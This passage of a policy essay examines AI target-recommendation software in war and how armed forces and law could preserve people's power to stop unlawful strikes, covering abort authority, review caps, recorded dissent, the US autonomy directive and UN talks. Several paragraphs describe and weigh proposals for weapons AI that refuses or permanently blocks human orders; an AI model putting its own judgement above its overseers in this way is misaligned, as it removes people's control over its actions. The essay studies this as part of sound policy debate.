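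At 50 targets a day, the software would produce 18,250 a year. Suppose commanders turn down one lawful target in five, however many there are, and each attack kills one civilian on average. Then 100 targets would lead to 80 attacks and 80 civilian deaths, while 18,250 targets would lead to 14,600 of each. Every attack could be proportionate, and the commanders would be no less merciful than before. To keep the number of attacks at 80, they would have to turn down 99.6 percent of the 18,250 targets.

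Commanders would also have less time to consider each target. A commander who received 100 targets a year would have more than three days for each, on average, while one who received 50 in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes.

This argument usefully corrects the fourth premise and comes from one of the people who proposed it. A person may be free to refuse each strike, but an army that submits enough strikes for approval still destroys far more than it could have before. The rule of proportionality does not prevent this, because it weighs each attack's harm against its military advantage and sets no limit on the total harm.

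The effect is not inevitable, because an army still needs bombs and crews for every attack. A longer list could even protect civilians by giving commanders more chances to find a target that offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. Much depends on whether commanders treat the list as a set of options or as a quota. Shereshevsky describes his argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy less without such software.

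He and Shany discuss, as one response, a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume an attack unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or it could allow civilian harm only when the target was especially valuable. Either rule would restore some of the limit that slow analysis used to impose. Shereshevsky warns that a stricter rule might also encourage defenders to hide more forces among civilians.

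### Machines that refuse orders

Even if software makes it harder for people to hold fire, perhaps it could also refuse some orders itself. Grimal and Pollard (2021) argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that future military AI should check human orders and reject unlawful ones. Soldiers who doubt an order have many reasons to obey it anyway, including loyalty to their comrades, fear of being called cowards and the risk of a court martial. A machine has no job or life to lose, and it could check an order against long legal manuals much faster than any commander.

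Their proposed system would examine an order in four stages:

1. It checks that the order is authentic.
2. It checks distinction, proportionality and precautions, and keeps checking them as the situation changes.
3. It compares the order with other applicable law, military manuals and the rules of engagement. It also looks for signs of an improper motive, such as revenge.
4. It either lets the order proceed or refuses it.

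The system could refuse in three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the person giving the order about the problem but lets them give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order but can still evaluate similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar orders in future. For an order to launch nuclear weapons, Grimal and Pollard favour passive refusal because they expect humans to keep making strategic decisions. The warning would work like a "gut feeling" that a submarine commander could take into account.

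They suggest that such a system might have prevented the *Vincennes* from shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988 by detecting the aircraft's identification signal. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had recorded a civilian signal and a climbing aircraft, but that the crew misreported these as a military signal and a descending F-14 fighter. A machine able to refuse the order might have helped by checking it against the recorded data rather than the crew's reports.

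A machine that can refuse would have been less help in Minab, because it is only as independent as its information. If it had checked the target against the military's own database, it would have found a naval base and let the strike proceed. The proportionality check is also much harder to build than the diagram of stages suggests, because the machine would have to estimate military advantage as well as civilian harm. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to the devices that stop an aircraft from stalling when a pilot makes an error. They acknowledge that those devices can fail, and that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

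The machine would not have spared Orwell's man in the trench either, because he was a lawful target. It might stop an unlawful attack, or one that broke an army's stricter rules. Grimal and Pollard considered whether it should also refuse orders that offend human dignity, as German law expects soldiers to do, but they decided against making this a separate test because dignity is too vague to measure.

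Software that checks orders might make it harder for a pilot to act on pity. If the system has found nothing wrong with an order, a pilot who refuses it has to explain why he knows better. Grimal and Pollard ask whether a pilot should face a court martial if he ignores a machine's advice to shoot and his side then loses the battle. They do not settle the question, but a pilot who expected such a trial would have one more reason to fire.

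Holland Michel raises a different objection in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, arguing that preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling them to follow it. He is responding to the common assumption that a weapon that refuses unlawful orders would help its users obey the law. Amnesty International, for example, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. If a commander orders an attack on a crowded market and the weapon does not fire, the result looks like compliance, but the commander has not complied with the law. Holland Michel argues that the commander has not quite broken it either, and is doing "some third thing", for which lawyers do not yet have a name.

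The people in the market would not care about this distinction, and their survival is a strong argument for the refusing weapon. The distinction matters more over time, because a commander who expects the weapon to catch unlawful orders may stop checking them, and the next order might contain an error that the weapon cannot detect. Sagan similarly feared that people take greater risks when they feel protected.

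Passive refusal avoids much of Holland Michel's objection. A commander who receives a warning about the market and cancels the attack has understood the problem and chosen to follow the law. But if the commander ignores the warning, the people in the market would have been safer with a weapon that refused to fire.

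## How can a chain be built so that people can stop it?

Besides using software that rejects unlawful orders, armed forces can make it easier for the people already in the chain to stop a bad strike. In Uruzgan, Kunduz and Minab, some of the people with evidence against the strike had no authority over it. Proposals for fixing this range from a radio call that anyone can make to limits that a commander sets before launch. None provides all six conditions for an effective opportunity to refuse, and several work only when combined with others.

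### Authority to call an abort

Close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, already has a procedure for stopping an attack at the last moment. A controller clears each attack and can call it off by saying "abort" over the radio, and the crew can also break off on its own judgement. Neither has to first prove that the attack is unlawful. An armed force could give the same authority to everyone who works on a strike, including the sensor operator and the imagery analyst.

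This would let the people with the best evidence stop the attack, provided they could also reach the weapon crew. In Uruzgan, the analysts in Florida would have had to ask the Predator crew to pass on an abort call. If they had shared a channel with the helicopter crews, they could have stopped the attack by saying "abort", which is harder to tone down than a description of a child.

In a networked chain, an abort must apply to the target as well as the crew. If an analyst stops one battery from firing on the clinic, the commander could give the task to another battery that never heard the abort. Software could prevent this by putting the target on hold for every weapon in the network until someone with authority lifts the hold.

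The evidence for abort calls comes from individual cases. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw bright clothing, and NATO planners halted the attacks on a Yugoslav convoy while an aircraft took a closer look. In both cases the people with doubts also controlled the attack. The headquarters responsible for the Kunduz gunship could have ordered a pause, but its staff asked questions while the crew kept firing. So people may need training to pause an attack before they ask questions, as well as the authority to pause it.

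The main drawback is that people will stop some lawful strikes by mistake. In the earlier model with five vetoes, they stop almost a quarter of all lawful strikes. A mistaken abort does less harm if it only delays the strike. The Kunduz crew, for example, could safely have spent ten minutes working out why there were two compounds. But a ten-minute delay could be fatal for troops under heavy fire. The commander therefore must be able to lift an abort at once, but should have to hear the reason for it first and answer for lifting it later.

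### The age and source of the evidence

Authority to abort doesn't help a gunner who has no reason to use it. The artillery crew firing on the clinic received only a grid reference. If the order had also included "ammunition store, last confirmed five weeks ago, one source, no open queries", the crew still couldn't have seen the clinic, but it would have known how old the claim was and could have asked for a newer picture.

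The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit. A gun crew at the end of a long chain may not count as relevant, and someone would have to decide how much of the evidence to send the crew.

People in the chain also need to use the same terms for how certain they are. A 2022 Pentagon plan told the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US officers, to standardise the terms that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that the work might not achieve what the plan intended, which the Joint Staff disputed. If "possible" means a 20 percent chance to an analyst and a 60 percent chance to a commander, the commander can misjudge the risk even when the analyst's wording is passed on exactly.

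Showing people more evidence does not always make them more cautious. In the second Israeli experiment, explanations made participants more willing to approve strikes that software recommended. In Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. Showing the date of the intelligence on the screen would therefore work better if combined with a rule. For example, the software could keep a fixed site off the strike list until someone had confirmed its use within the past six months.

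Such a rule takes analysts' time, and longer target lists take more. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because a crew can learn that a claim rests on one source from last year without learning who or what the source is.

### Minimum times and limits on targets

A reviewer who sees that the evidence is old also needs time to do something about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

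The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation, and that taking more than about seven adds little. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic situation. Five seconds may be enough to notice that the object on the screen is a bus, but not to find out who is in a building. The officers who described spending 20 seconds on each name in Gaza would have met this standard four times over. The group says that the five seconds are necessary for human judgement but don't guarantee it.

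For target lists, it is useful to measure review time in minutes per target. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, assuming people make the decisions one after another. To spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, an armed force would need about 167 hours of work, or 21 reviewers each working an eight-hour shift. That is a modest number of people for a campaign of that size, although getting new pictures might be harder than finding more reviewers.

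If each review must last a minimum time, an officer who has already decided can simply wait for it to run out. A cap on the number of targets per reviewer works better, because an officer who finishes early gets no extra work. With a cap of 40 targets in an eight-hour shift, an officer has an average of 12 minutes for each, and can spend two minutes on an obvious case and an hour on a doubtful one. A cap would also restore some of the practical limit on destruction that Shereshevsky fears software will remove.

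A chain built this way will let some fleeting targets escape. Commanders will want exceptions for a rocket crew about to fire, and on a busy day they may come to treat most targets as exceptions. Publishing the number of waivers would at least reveal this.

### Independent civilian-harm review

A reviewer who spends more time with a false file may only become more confident in it. An independent civilian-harm team instead asks who lives and works around the target before looking at why staff chose it. Like the person with a recent photograph in the earlier model, the team does not depend on the original record.

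The Pentagon's 2022 plan also called for red teams, outside groups that challenge a plan, to help prevent mistaken identifications. In 2023 the Army reopened a school to train them but later stopped paying for the instructors, according to the DoD Inspector General.

There is no direct measure of how many bad strikes such teams prevent, and even in Minab nobody can be sure that the missing review would have found the school. Hitting the wrong building also wastes a missile and leaves the enemy unharmed, and officials from the Joint Staff and regional commands told the inspector general that cutting this work endangers US forces and makes failed strikes more likely.

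The team requires salaries and adds some delay. Its independence depends on who controls its members' careers. If the officer who wants the strike writes the reviewers' performance reports, the reviewers have a reason to find no problems. If planners can leave the team out, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike, its skill makes no difference. The review needs to be compulsory for at least some targets, such as fixed sites near housing, and an unanswered objection should hold up the strike.

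The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI for some of this work, as a "live red team" that continually tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could be fast enough for a large campaign. But an AI reviewer, like a machine that refuses orders, would need evidence from outside the targeting database, such as recent satellite images, school websites and lists of clinics.

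### Recorded dissent

Anyone in the chain could be allowed to record a doubt in the target's file. The entry would show who raised the doubt and when, stay in the file at every later stage, and hold up the strike until the approving officer had answered it. An honest doubt that proved mistaken would not count against the person who raised it.

This mainly protects people from being ruined for speaking up. US law already forbids reprisals against service members who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including when they report it to their own chain of command. Recording a doubt would also help the gunner who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his order is unlawful. If his entry automatically paused the strike, he would not have disobeyed anyone.

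The volunteer's dilemma suggests how much protecting people who refuse might matter. If protection reduced what a refuser loses from a quarter to a tenth of what each person gains when the strike stops, the chance that none of five people refuses would fall from 0.18 to about 0.06. This assumes that all five know the strike is unlawful. Milgram's participants were far more likely to quit after seeing others quit unharmed, so people might voice more doubts if they could see that others had recorded theirs without harming their careers.

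A written record of doubts has to appear where the approving officer will see it. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab shows that a record is not enough by itself. If analysts record a doubt about every target to protect themselves, officers will stop reading the entries. Asking each person to name a fact that would settle the doubt, such as what a picture from this week shows, would discourage empty entries. Some superiors will still dislike entries that a prosecutor might read, and may press their staff to raise doubts only in conversation.

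### When seconds decide

Missile defence often leaves no time for any of these measures. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, its operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nobody can ask for another picture or answer a recorded doubt in that time. Waiting is also dangerous, because a real missile could kill everyone at the base, whereas holding fire beside the village school keeps the children safe while people think.

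People therefore have to make the important choices earlier. Before an attack, a commander can decide which part of the sky the battery should cover automatically, how fast and how steeply an object must be moving before the battery fires, and which corridor friendly aircraft will use. If an officer learns that several Tornados are due home within 20 minutes, the officer could refuse to switch on automatic fire until they land, or exclude their corridor. This would protect the pilots better than a last-second veto, because the officer has time to check the flight schedule and weigh the danger of leaving a gap in the defense.

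After the Tornado incident, the US Army tried to restore a human decision late in the chain by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that someone had to take a deliberate step before they could fire. In the next fatal mistake, which killed an American pilot, a tactical director ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare them. The change of status made the system fire automatically, which the director had either never known would happen or had forgotten under pressure. People can use a stopping point only if they know which action stops the weapon and which one releases it.

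Commanders can set limits in advance for other fast weapons too. They might allow a weapon to attack only radars, only in an uninhabited valley and only for 30 minutes, and have it break off if it loses contact or detects something its instructions don't cover. They could also limit it to places like those where engineers tested it. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's image recognition, trained mainly on pictures from Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until engineers added satellite images from there.

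For slow weapons, such as an underwater vehicle on a months-long patrol, Devitt would speed up the simulations behind her proposed advance control directives, so that commanders could see the results of their choices in one sitting. For a swarm, commanders would study the outcomes of many simulated runs. After an accident, investigators could also compare the weapon's behaviour with the written directive.

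Setting limits early gives people time and authority, and lets them refuse conditions they find unacceptable. But at that stage they cannot know who will be near a particular target. Devitt offers a method rather than a tested system, and acknowledges that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. Advance limits are therefore a good substitute for a late decision against incoming missiles, but a poor one when the strike can wait, as it often can when the target is a building.

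### The US directive and its successor

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Besides "appropriate levels of human judgment", it contains several more specific requirements:

- A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input.
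- The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This might have helped the Patriot's tactical director, and the operator of Trabucco's imagined drone.
- Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.
- Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it.

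Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects do not need that senior approval if an operator supervises them. This exemption is consistent with the argument for deciding early in missile defence, but the objects can be aircraft with people inside, as they were when the Patriot killed pilots.

The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside it, even though a false entry in such software can lead to an attack as surely as a faulty missile can. CSIS's proposal to count such software as a weapon system would bring it under the directive.

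The rules may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, apparently with no public announcement of a new version.

A Senate committee approved stricter wording the same month as the memorandum. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes requirements for a way to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, which might show how often doubts stop a strike in time.

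The House version was less specific, and it was unclear whether the Senate text would become law. Its prospects may improve after the Democrats' election victory. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the committee based most of the text on, is in line to chair that committee in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once forces were using it. Some projects were still at an early stage, and ten answers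 cannot represent 300 projects. But the office that teaches these guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon plan that called for red teams and clearer terms for doubt was meant to reduce civilian harm across the US armed forces. It set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by September 2025. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had set up a specialist centre, hired staff and written new policies.

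Then the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army separately proposed drastic cuts. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials behaved as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped funding a database on civilian harm that was months from its first use. In a May 2026 review, the inspector general concluded that the department had not fully achieved any of the objectives by the deadline, though the Joint Staff replied that one was complete.

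Federal law still requires the specialist centre and a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with that policy and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy did not accept that a plan was needed, so the recommendation remained unresolved. Just Security reads the findings as evidence that the Pentagon is already breaking its own policy and federal law. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" for understating the damage, according to The Intercept (2026).

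Losing the database makes it harder to learn from mistakes. On the day the report came out, the commander of the war against Iran said that US forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept also reported that ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that his cuts had left the department unable to comply with the law.

### The UN talks

International rules have moved more slowly. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had agreed on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons but not on whether the instrument should be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

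The review conference in November left that question open. The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a treaty.

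The UN disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted it and urged states to act on a resolution from the month before, in which 163 of them had called for negotiations, Anews reports. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

Even a strong treaty of this kind would leave much of the engagement chain unchanged, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. People approved the targets in Minab and, by the officers' account, in Gaza.

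### Halt, redesign or decide earlier?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics of the current system broadly agree on this but draw very different conclusions.

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), Article 36 calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. Guyot and Moyes argue that biased data can lead to wrongful attacks, that the systems encourage mass surveillance, and that in practice their use has led to more attacks with little human evaluation. They also want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. That would give civilians a kind of refusal of their own, though it is hard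 to see how someone in a war zone could enforce that right against an enemy's intelligence service.

War on the Rocks' article proposes keeping the software and redesigning the oversight. Governments would agree in advance which judgements must remain human, make the systems auditable and use AI to improve scrutiny. In one of its examples, forces may lawfully kill an enemy commander who is about to disappear, but he is in contact with people exploring a ceasefire, and a strike would almost certainly end the talks. Under British targeting doctrine, one adviser assesses whether an attack would be legal and another assesses whether it would be wise. The article argues that no algorithm can settle the second question, which is a practical reason to protect the power to withhold a lawful attack.

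Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. If reliable clues distinguish a dangerous van from a harmless one, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he doubts that a tired person with seconds to decide would do better. He argues that leaders should decide beforehand how many missed threats they will accept to avoid a wrongful attack, and that operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is failing rather than overrule single decisions.

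Santoro is right that somebody must choose the balance of errors in advance, and missile defence supports his view of late overrides. But he assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does. The Kunduz sensor operator had found a second compound, and the helicopter crews in Uruzgan could see clothing that nobody had mentioned to them. Watching for patterns would also have helped little in Minab, where one wrong record among a thousand mostly sound ones was enough to destroy a school.

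A halt would prevent software from multiplying errors, but it would not have corrected that record, or helped in Uruzgan or Kunduz, where people identified the targets themselves. Redesign addresses more of the causes, and most of its parts cost little compared with a missile campaign, but it depends on armed forces building the safeguards before they increase the pace. Article 36 has good reason to doubt that they will, because since 2025 the Pentagon has sped up its targeting while its civilian-harm programme has fallen apart. A government that wanted to keep the software could meet much of this objection by making the safeguards a condition of its use. No target could then go on the list without a recent check and an answer to every recorded doubt.
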